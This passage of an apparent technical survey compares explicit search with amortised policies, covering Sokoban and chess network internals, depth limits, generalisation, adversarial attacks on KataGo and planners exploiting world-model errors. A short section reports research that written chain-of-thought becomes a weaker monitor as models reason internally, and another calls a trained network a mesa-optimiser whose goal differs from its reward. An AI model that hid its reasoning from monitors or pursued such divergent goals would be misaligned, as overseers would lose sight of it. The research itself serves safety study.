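To test whether planning depends on these path values, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased them. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 stored numbers reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path values reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger drop is not only due to erasing more numbers. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections that carry out the fourth step left both routes active.

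It is harder to say whether the network evaluates its alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by their definition. They could not find a value for each plan, and the waiting time a level needed did not correspond to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. The 2025 analysis found that the path values work partly like a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the path with the higher value. But they do not represent a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

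The network therefore chooses a route through something closer to a race than a comparison of predicted costs. A race often picks the same route as a comparison would, but it is a weaker form of evaluation than CEM's. The detailed account comes from one small network on one kind of puzzle, although four other training runs produced the same main mechanisms.

### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

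In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved in a single pass but a smaller network did not. In a typical example, White gives up a knight (move 1), Black captures it (move 2) and White checkmates with a rook (move 3).

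If the network looks ahead to the rook's move, it should store information about that move. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activations of one square into the run on the original position and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands had a large effect, enough on average to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect.

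They also found a part of the network that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It has 4,096 connection strengths for each position, and setting just one of them to zero cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles, disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose another. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but probes were much less accurate for the seventh, which seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Future moves affected the output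 considerably more in some types of position than in others.

Leela's network learned to predict the visit counts of a tree search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed version of that search. DRC is better evidence that look-ahead can develop from rewards alone.

### When look-ahead does not decide the move

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network favoured after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

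Jenner and colleagues' methods showed that the network was looking ahead in these puzzles too. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and in most cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured a shift towards safer play in the late layers and tested whether this caused the errors. Editing the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, the same edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

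When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average, so a faulty training target does not explain these failures. The full program also recovered the solutions once it had enough time to search. Search can override a general preference for safe moves, but inside the network, look-ahead is only one of several influences, and that preference, which is sensible in most games, can outweigh it.

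### What remains of the contrast

The table applies the four criteria to both networks, with CEM for comparison.

| Criterion | CEM | DRC in Sokoban | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents future states | full rollouts | yes, as paths; most box moves up to 50 steps ahead | partly; future moves, weakly up to the seventh |
| Evaluates alternatives | a cost for every plan | partly; competing routes suppress each other | some evidence of several lines, but no known scoring |
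| Revises its plan | every round | yes, erases and replaces routes | preferred move changes between layers, but this may not be revision of a plan |
| Gains from more steps | usually | yes, up to a point | cannot take more steps in one pass |

DRC is close enough to search that it would be misleading to call it just a table of learned reactions. Leela's network clearly looks ahead in some positions, but the evidence that it searches is weaker.

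Both are still fully amortised by Amos's definition, which does not depend on what happens inside the network. They also lack CEM's flexibility when the model or the cost function changes. DRC's partial model of the game and its preferences among routes are spread through its weights. Changing them deliberately took detailed analysis, even though the network has only 1.3 million parameters.

Internal search weakens Millidge's argument that amortised systems will stay close to familiar behaviour, because a network that assembles routes from general rules can produce a plan that never occurred in training. Taufeeque and colleagues describe DRC as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from its training reward, since its path values ignore the cost of each step. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but an observer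 could not have discovered it from the training rewards.

### The limit set by depth

A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer depends on the output of the one before. The network can therefore carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. Widening the layers lets it do more computation in parallel but does not add steps.

A network with 15 layers may still be able to plan more than 15 moves ahead. Suppose every square on a map has an arrow to the next square. One layer could work out where two arrows lead, the next could combine pairs of those results to cover four, and six layers could cover $2^6 = 64$. But this shortcut works because the arrows are already known. In a puzzle, the best way to continue after one push may depend on the outcome of another, so this doubling may not be possible.

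Leela's playing strength depends heavily on its last few layers. Sandmann and colleagues found that it played at a rating of 1117 when moves were read off three layers before the end, compared with 2268 for the full network. A network trained from the start with fewer layers would probably score above 1117, because training would adapt it to the shorter computation.

Recurrence relaxes the limit by reusing the same layers. DRC passes through $3 \times 3 = 9$ layers before each move, and five idle steps add 45 more. But extra steps help only if the computation remains stable. Taufeeque and colleagues tested an adapted version of DRC on long zigzag levels. It solved them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, regardless of the number of idle steps. In the 2025 work, making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong helped long routes persist, and the network solved a 40×40 level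 after training only on 10×10 boards.

Language models can also add steps by writing out their reasoning. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model with 50 layers that immediately gives a one-token answer can use 50 layers of computation in sequence. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can use about 50,000. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can use $T$ written steps to solve any problem that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

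### Written search and direct answers in language models

Some researchers have trained transformers to write out a search. Searchformer (Lehnert et al., 2024) learned to reproduce the steps of A* on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Further training on its own shorter solutions taught it to find optimal plans in fewer steps than A*. Stream of Search (Gandhi et al., 2024) trained a model on text from an arithmetic game, including wrong turns and backtracking. The model solved more problems than one trained only on correct solutions.

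These models amortise the choice of what to explore next, but they still use computation on each new problem. They search in text, which a reader can follow, but usually no separate program checks their predictions.

Distillation trains a model to give the answer without the written steps, which is amortisation in much the same sense as training a network on CEM's plans. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber gradually removed the intermediate steps from a small model's training examples until it could multiply two nine-digit numbers directly, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on answers failed beyond four digits. The depth limit still applies, however. In the same year, Yu and colleagues distilled several kinds of written deliberation into direct answers, but could not do so for step-by-step reasoning on harder mathematics problems.

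General training also improves direct answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately after its initial training. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a less reliable way to monitor models as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps.

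Models that write out their reasoning steps may still depend on them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. A model can get better at answering directly and still rely on written steps for problems that need more sequential steps than its layers can perform.

The correlation with perplexity does not show whether better models search internally. They might carry out more steps of reasoning in each pass, or recognise more problems and need fewer steps. Telling these apart would require experiments like those on DRC, which change the internal computation and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

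Network design could make written steps less necessary. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Like DRC's repeated passes, this adds sequential steps without adding text that a person could read.

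## When the goal, the task or the layout changes

A designer can give CEM a new cost function without retraining anything, so search seems to have an advantage whenever conditions differ from those in training. The size of that advantage depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

A robot that has learned to push a block onto a target might face any of the following changes.

| Change | Example | What training has fixed in a policy's weights | What search can recompute |
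|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or distance to the goal | the block starts in a corner, or farther from the target | which commands suit which starts and goals | a plan from the actual start, if the horizon is long enough |
| Task or reward | the robot must now keep the block off the target | the objective that its actions serve | a plan under the new cost |
| Layout | someone puts a wall across the table | routes that worked in the training layouts | a new route, if the model predicts what the wall does |
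| Physics | the block is heavier | how hard to push | nothing new until the model changes, though replanning corrects some errors |

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) defines *procedural* generalisation as coping with new layouts or a new appearance, and *task* generalisation as coping with a new reward function. The basic rules of the environment stay the same in both cases, so neither term covers a change in physics.

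A toy example shows how these changes differ. A robot at position 0 on a line can move by +1 or −1, and its goal is at 3. A policy trained to approach goals outputs +1. Search chooses the same action because its model predicts a distance of 2 after +1 and 4 after −1. If the goal moves to −3, both switch to −1, since the policy receives the goal as an input. If the task changes to staying away from the goal, search only has to maximise the predicted distance instead of minimising it, but the policy keeps approaching. If the goal is back at 3 and someone reverses the motor's wiring, both choose +1 and the robot moves the wrong way, because the search model still predicts the old effect and the policy still outputs the action it learned.

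### The argument for search and its weak points

The case for search can be set out in steps:

1. Training fits a policy to its training problems, so its actions may be wrong for other problems.
2. Search works out each action afresh from the world model and the cost function.
3. The world model stays accurate when the goal, the task or the layout changes.
4. Search therefore copes better with such changes.

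The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true, but each has exceptions.

A policy can respond to a change that appears in its inputs, such as a new goal image or a picture of a new maze. Whether it responds well depends on how varied its training was. Anand and colleagues point out that a larger number of training environments covers the range of possible environments more densely, which makes generalisation easier. The Sokoban network DRC, for example, solved nearly all new levels in the easiest set without explicit search.

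The training method also affects how well a planner copes with change. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, added noise to the vehicle's controls. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, kept all its driving scores above 85. Two planners trained by imitation did much worse, and they lost about 10 points more when the noise persisted from one moment to the next than when it was independent at each moment. Reinforcement learning exposes a planner to the results of its own mistakes during training, so compounding errors are less of a problem for it.

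Search rarely uses only a model and a cost. TD-MPC2, for example, also relies on a policy and a value function that both reflect the old task. Byravan and colleagues found that a proposal from a different task can even slow learning. Only a search like plain CEM, with a cost the designer can rewrite, fully matches the description in step 2.

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and tested it on new levels. It did better than a closely matched agent that learned action values without a model. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the benefit was smaller when the test tasks had new reward functions. MuZero searches with learned predictions of rewards and values, so a new reward function can't be plugged directly into the search. The comparison is also weak evidence about search at test time, because the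 other agent had no model during training either.

The world model can fail even if the physics stay the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluates policies less accurately the more they differ from the ones that collected its training data. A new task usually requires different actions, so the search moves towards the states and actions where the model is least reliable. MuZero's policy network counteracts this by keeping the search close to familiar actions, but that also limits how much planning can improve on the policy.

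Changes outside the planner can have the same effect. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) kept a driving planner's world model fixed and changed the low-level controller, which turns planned paths into steering and acceleration. The original planner chose paths that the new controllers did not follow as predicted. Across ten new controllers, a method that accounted for the controller's behaviour raised the average score only from 88.0 to 88.6, but it raised the score on the subset of low-scoring cases from 32.0 to 46.1.

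### Five policies and one planner

The most detailed comparison of trained policies with search under these changes is in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, by Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They generated 23 datasets in two simulated navigation environments and trained five kinds of policy and one world model on them. The datasets contained states and actions but no rewards.

Four of the policies take a goal as input. GCBC clones the recorded actions, and the other three, CRL, GCIQL and HIQL, use reinforcement learning. The fifth, HILP, first learns an encoding in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, then trains a policy to move in any given direction in that encoding. The planner combines the world model PLDM with MPPI search. It draws 500 samples and sums the predicted distance to the goal over the whole plan, which discourages delay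 more than scoring only the end point would.

The first environment has two rooms with a single door between them. The agent has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room, and the wall and door never move. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on 3 million recorded steps, then repeated the test with the same amount of data from episodes in which the agent never went through the door. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs.

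| Method | Good data | No recorded door crossings |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PLDM with search | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner came last when the data was good and the environment was familiar. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from good data because it uses the data only to learn how actions change the state. Its cost function may also be part of the reason, as it was in LeWorldModel's version of the task.

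When the data contained no door crossings, no recording connected the start and goal of any test problem. The planner's success rate fell by more than half but stayed above those of the four goal-conditioned policies. HILP's success rate did not fall, so a trained policy can handle new combinations of start and goal without succeeding less often, at least when its encoding captures how far apart states really are.

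Cutting the recorded episodes from 91 steps to 16 had a similar effect. The longest routes between the rooms take about 90 steps, so many test goals were much farther away than any goal in training. The goal-conditioned policies failed, but HILP and the planner could still combine short pieces of experience into a long route. GC-IDM's success on Push-T also fell as goals got farther away, although its training had included goals at those distances.

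The planner performed best on small datasets, succeeding in almost half of the episodes with only a few thousand recorded steps. It also outperformed the goal-conditioned policies when the recordings contained purely random movement, which shows what each action does but rarely gets far.

### A reversed task and new mazes

Sobal and colleagues set a new task in which another agent chased the controlled one along the shortest path. Without further training, the controlled agent had to keep its distance for 100 steps. The planner received the chaser's position as its goal and reversed the sign of its cost. HILP reversed its direction of movement. The other policies could not do the task because they can only approach a goal.

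The planner escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther from the chaser. This supports the claim that search adapts more easily to a new cost, but the evidence covers only one new task, the exact opposite of the old one. HILP could also be run on this task, which shows that a policy can be applied to some new tasks if its designers give it a suitable input.

The second environment tested new layouts. A ball with momentum had to roll through a maze on a 4×4 grid with half to three quarters of the cells open. Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, always with a million recorded steps in total, and tested them on 40 new ones. The planner did best and could solve new mazes after training on only five, while the policies mostly failed.

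In a further test with five training mazes, Sobal and colleagues grouped the new mazes by how many cells differed from the nearest training maze. The policies did worse as this number grew, but the planner kept succeeding. The mazes themselves were not too hard for the policies, since every method succeeded in at least 97% of episodes when trained and tested on a single layout.

The policies received a picture of the maze, which gave them enough information to find a new route, but forty layouts were evidently too few for them to learn how to use it. The world model's task was easier because it only had to learn to predict what happens when the ball meets a wall, which is the same in every maze. Search could then combine these predictions into a route.

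The design of the networks may explain part of the planner's success. For the mazes, Sobal and colleagues built a very small world model, with about 54,000 parameters, entirely from convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and the encoding kept the maze as a 26×26 grid, so what the model learned about a wall in one place applied to walls everywhere else. The policies used standard networks without this design. Training a policy with a similar grid-shaped network, like DRC's, would show how much of the difference comes from search.

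The planner's flexibility also required much more time. In the two-room environment, an episode took about 100 times as long with search (13.4 seconds) as with GCIQL (0.12 seconds).

### Isolating the effect of amortisation

None of the five policies learned from the planner. They had different training objectives and, in the mazes, a different kind of network, so Sobal and colleagues' study does not show what happens to a planner's performance when a network amortises it. An experiment that isolates this effect would go as follows:

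1. Train a world model, choose a cost and a search method, and then freeze all three.
2. Run the search on many training problems and train a network to reproduce its plans, preferably with DAgger.
3. Test the search and the network on familiar problems.
4. Change the start, the task, the layout or the physics, one at a time, and test both again.

Let $S$ be the success rate. The effect of amortisation on generalisation is then

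$$\Delta = \left[ S_{\text{search}}^{\text{new}} - S_{\text{network}}^{\text{new}} \right] - \left[ S_{\text{search}}^{\text{old}} - S_{\text{network}}^{\text{old}} \right].$$

The second bracket subtracts the gap between search and the network on familiar problems. If search succeeds in 90% of familiar cases and 70% of new ones, and the network in 85% and 45%, then $\Delta$ is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. Comparing the model's predicted costs for the two sets of plans would also show whether the network's plans had become worse under the model or the model had become less accurate.

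The closest experiment on new layouts is Hamrick and colleagues' test of MuZero in Minipacman, a simple maze game. MuZero's policy learns from its own search, so the test compares a planner with a network that amortises it. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new mazes with different amounts of search. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and scores dropped sharply beyond that.

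Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator was exact, the remaining errors came from the policy and value function that guided the search. Hamrick and colleagues note that search suffers if the policy and value function do not generalise, but if they do, it is unclear why the system needs a model at all.

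A more recent experiment comes close to the ideal design for disturbances. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) froze trained TD-MPC2 agents and trained a small network to copy their planner's actions. They compared the network with the planner on 103 simulated tasks, then compared them again with noise in the observations and actions, sudden kicks, sustained pushes and a change in gravity, all at once. The table gives the average results, with $\Delta$ calculated from them. DMControl tasks mostly involve making simulated bodies move or balance, and are scored out of 1,000. The other figures are success rates in percent.

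| Tasks | Planner, normal | Planner, disturbed | Network, normal | Network, disturbed | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 820 | 616 | 623 | 405 | 14 |
| Meta-World | 84 | 51 | 87 | 47 | 7 |
| MyoSuite | 40 | 40 | 35 | 32 | 3 |
| ManiSkill2 | 65 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 3 |

Goh and colleagues conclude that the network is more sensitive to the disturbances than the planner, because it lost 35% of its score on DMControl and 46% of its success rate on Meta-World, while the planner lost 25% and 39%. On DMControl, however, the network's percentage loss was larger largely because it started from a lower score. It lost 218 points and the planner lost 204, so most of the gap between them was already there in normal conditions.

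All values of $\Delta$ are positive but small. The margins of error on the disturbed averages are about 100 points for DMControl and 10 for Meta-World, and they are much wider for ManiSkill2. These margins mostly reflect differences between tasks, so comparing the planner and the network task by task might still reveal a reliable effect. The disturbed tests also had one task fewer, which could affect the smaller groups.

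This experiment does not cover new goals, rewards or layouts. It also mixes changes that should affect the two methods differently. A kick puts the robot in an unfamiliar state where the world model may still be accurate, which should favour the planner. A change in gravity, however, makes the model wrong for both methods. The network learned only from states the planner had visited, so training it with DAgger might have narrowed the difference in both conditions.

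Goh and colleagues also built a system that uses the network in familiar states and the planner elsewhere. It measures how unusual the current encoding $z$ is with

$$g(z) = (z - \bar z)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the encodings that the network normally encounters. If $g(z)$ exceeds a threshold, the planner chooses the action. With one threshold, the planner handled 18% of the steps on DMControl in normal conditions and 45% under disturbance. The system kept 95% of the planner's disturbed score and took half as long per step. But $g$ depends only on the state. If the task changed while the states looked familiar, the system would continue to use the network.

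### How far search repairs a Go program

A Go program, like a chess program, can search with the exact rules of the game, so any errors come from inaccurate network outputs or too little search. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a policy and value network with Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this combination handles unfamiliar positions created by an opponent that deliberately seeks out its weaknesses.

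Researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves. The best attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo's network greatly overestimates the ring's safety, and the attacker eventually captures it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

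The table shows how often the attacker won against KataGo with different amounts of search. A visit is one pass down the search tree.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rates have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points, but search clearly reduced the losses without coming close to eliminating them.

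The reason is that the search uses the same value network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture. If the last chance to save the ring comes 20 moves before the capture, the search has to follow the right line almost to the end before it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. The policy network may direct most of the visits to other lines.

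These win rates are a worst case. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker to find positions where KataGo fails, including when it searches, so the results do not show how much search helps in unfamiliar positions that arise by chance. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat KataGo, even when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

### Later defences

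After the attack became known, KataGo's developers started some of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks resisted the original attacker well. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional layers process the board. The table shows the results of new attacks on each defence.

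| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
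| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Rows for the same defence can involve different attackers, which is why the win rate after nine rounds appears to rise again at 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so eight times as much search nearly eliminated that weakness. A different attacker, from the final round of training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The 91% result in the first row came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules against repeating a position then stop it from recapturing. This attack also became less effective with more search.

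Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that doesn't change takes relatively little computation, but that training KataGo against one kind of ring did not reliably protect it from slightly different ones. People who know the trick find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

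## When the world model is wrong as well

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, but a robot's search usually relies on a learned world model, which can be wrong about what an action does. A more thorough search may then return a worse plan.

### Why search favours overestimated plans

Suppose a robot has one good plan, which leaves a block 2 cm from the target, and many bad plans, which leave it 10 cm away. The world model predicts the correct distance for the good plan and for 99% of the bad ones, but it predicts 1 cm for the other 1%. If the search compares the good plan with 10 bad ones, there is a 10% chance that a bad plan looks best. With 300 bad plans, the chance is 95%. The model's average error on the bad plans is only 0.09 cm, so it would still do well on an ordinary accuracy test.

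This is the *optimiser's curse*: choosing the option with the best estimate favours options whose estimates are too good. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that the loss depends on the model's errors for just two plans. Let $f$ be the predicted cost and $c$ the real cost. If $y_s$ has the lowest predicted cost among the candidates and $y^\circ$ the lowest real cost, then

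$$c(y_s) - c(y^\circ) \le |c(y_s) - f(y_s)| + |c(y^\circ) - f(y^\circ)| .$$

In the example, the robot loses 8 cm by choosing a bad plan, and the two errors are 9 cm and 0. Making the model more accurate on other plans would not help.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that if policies can change over time without restriction, a model reverses at least one pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or rates them all the same. The theorem does not establish how much performance would suffer from such a reversal, or whether a search would find it.

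Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often search finds such errors. They carried out CEM's plan after every round of the search, not just the last. On Wall, a two-room task for the world model DINO-WM, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The table gives the share of problems that a plan from an earlier round solved but the final plan did not.

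| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 47% | – |
| LeWorldModel, OGBench-Cube | 16% | 17% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 8% | – |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | – |

CEM's tendency to abandon working plans when using LeWorldModel may explain part of GC-IDM's advantage. GC-IDM clearly outperformed CEM on Reacher, where CEM often abandoned working plans, but only matched it on Push-T, where CEM rarely did.

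The result for DINO-WM on Wall comes from an unusual mismatch in the training data. The agent moves twice as far per action in the recorded images as in the recorded positions. The model learned from both and underestimated the effect of each action, so the search chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model, CEM succeeded in 82% of problems and lost only 5% of those it had solved. Replanning also hid the fault, since CEM reached 88% success with the original model when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan a second time.

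### How a trained planner absorbs the same errors

A network trained to lower a predicted cost is pushed towards plans whose cost the model underestimates, just as a search is. In the block example, these would be the bad plans with a predicted distance of 1 cm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that planning uses a model's predictions only to choose the immediate action, whereas training on imagined experience carries their errors into the policy and the value function. The network then repeats the mistake in every similar situation.

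Errors that stay the same may be the most harmful. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) studied world models that run at low numerical precision and found that the damage to planning depended less on the size of the rounding errors than on whether they persisted from one round of search to the next. Redrawing the errors at random each round reduced the damage. If the same holds in training, freezing the world model would make its errors more harmful, because they would stay the same over thousands of updates.

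New experience can correct the model, but a system trained only on recordings gets none. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports this problem in DreamerV3, whose policy exploited the model's inaccuracies and drifted towards states the recordings did not cover. A network that copies CEM's plans would inherit such errors. GC-IDM avoids this because it learns from demonstrations instead.

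Designers can penalise plans that leave the training data. A common method trains several models and subtracts their disagreement $u$ from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \beta\, u(s,a).$$

Suppose five models predict distances of 1, 9, 10, 10 and 10 cm for a bad plan, while all five predict 2 cm for a good one. The standard deviations are 3.5 cm for the bad plan and 0 for the good one. Adding them to the first model's predictions gives 4.5 cm for the bad plan and 2 cm for the good one, so the good plan ranks first.

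*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested this penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. Without it, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited states where the models disagreed more. A larger $\beta$ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but lowered the imagined reward. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), which deals with traffic merging onto a motorway, also cuts imagined rollouts short when uncertainty grows too large. LePlanner's penalty on unusual commands is a simpler version of the same idea.

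Disagreement between models doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, still well below the 82% reached with corrected data. This may be because all five had learned from the same faulty positions.

Tian and colleagues did better with a *round-trip check*. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five commands between them. The search then penalises plans whose commands do not match the estimate. Success rose to 76% on Wall and from 70% to 81% on OGBench-Cube with replanning, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. Where exploitation was rare, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. A similar penalty could be added to the training loss of an amortised planner, but Tian and colleagues applied it only to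 search.

### The mismatch between training a model and planning with it

World models learn from recordings, often of competent behaviour, but a planner uses them to compare action sequences that may look nothing like the recordings. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect as the real distance to the goal minus the predicted distance. On the PointMaze task, this difference grew as gradient-based planning went on. It was almost zero with CEM, which agrees with the 0% in the table above, but the results on Wall show that CEM is not always so robust.

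Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations and designed a remedy for each. Gradient steps may carry the plan into states missing from the model's training data, or the predicted cost may be so uneven that the planner gets stuck in poor solutions. The first remedy, *online world modelling*, applies the idea of DAgger to the model instead of the policy. It runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and trains the model on the outcomes.

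The second, *adversarial world modelling*, looks for small changes to the state and the action that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model to predict well despite them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \max_{\delta_z, \delta_a} \lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 \right].$$

The changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have a fixed maximum size. Because the correct answer stays the same, the model learns to respond less abruptly to small changes, which smooths the predicted cost. The table gives success rates with DINO-WM.

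| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

With adversarial training, gradient planning matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Online training did not help on two of the three tasks, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering more states is not enough. This may depend on the planner, since Sommer and Schilling improved RP1 by fine-tuning the world model on the planner's own results and then retraining the planner.

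Gradients do not always make exploitation worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that planners with and without gradient refinement overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount.

RP1 and LePlanner also train on gradients through a world model, so a smoother model might help them too, but Agrawal and colleagues tested only planners that optimise each plan separately.

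### Updating the model while the robot acts

Each executed command reveals what the model should have predicted. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, use this to correct the model during an episode:

1. Plan with the current model and execute the first five commands.
2. Compare the state that the model predicted with the encoding of the new image.
3. Take one gradient step to reduce the prediction error on the last five such transitions, changing only a few layers.
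4. Plan again with the updated model.

At the end of the episode, the model returns to its original parameters. An update adds at most 0.03 seconds per plan.

In one experiment, the world model was trained on pushing blocks of four shapes and was also tested on three new ones. AdaJEPA nearly doubled the success rate on the new shapes and raised it by more than 20 percentage points on the familiar ones. It helped most when data were scarce. For a model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape, AdaJEPA raised the success rate on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 43.5%.

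Wang and colleagues used PointMaze for changes of physics and layout. The table gives success with CEM over 150 episodes. The last two columns differ in which layer of the predictor the update changes.

| Condition | Frozen model | Last layer updated | First layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze and physics | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| A fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| 20 times the damping | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
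| New mazes | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

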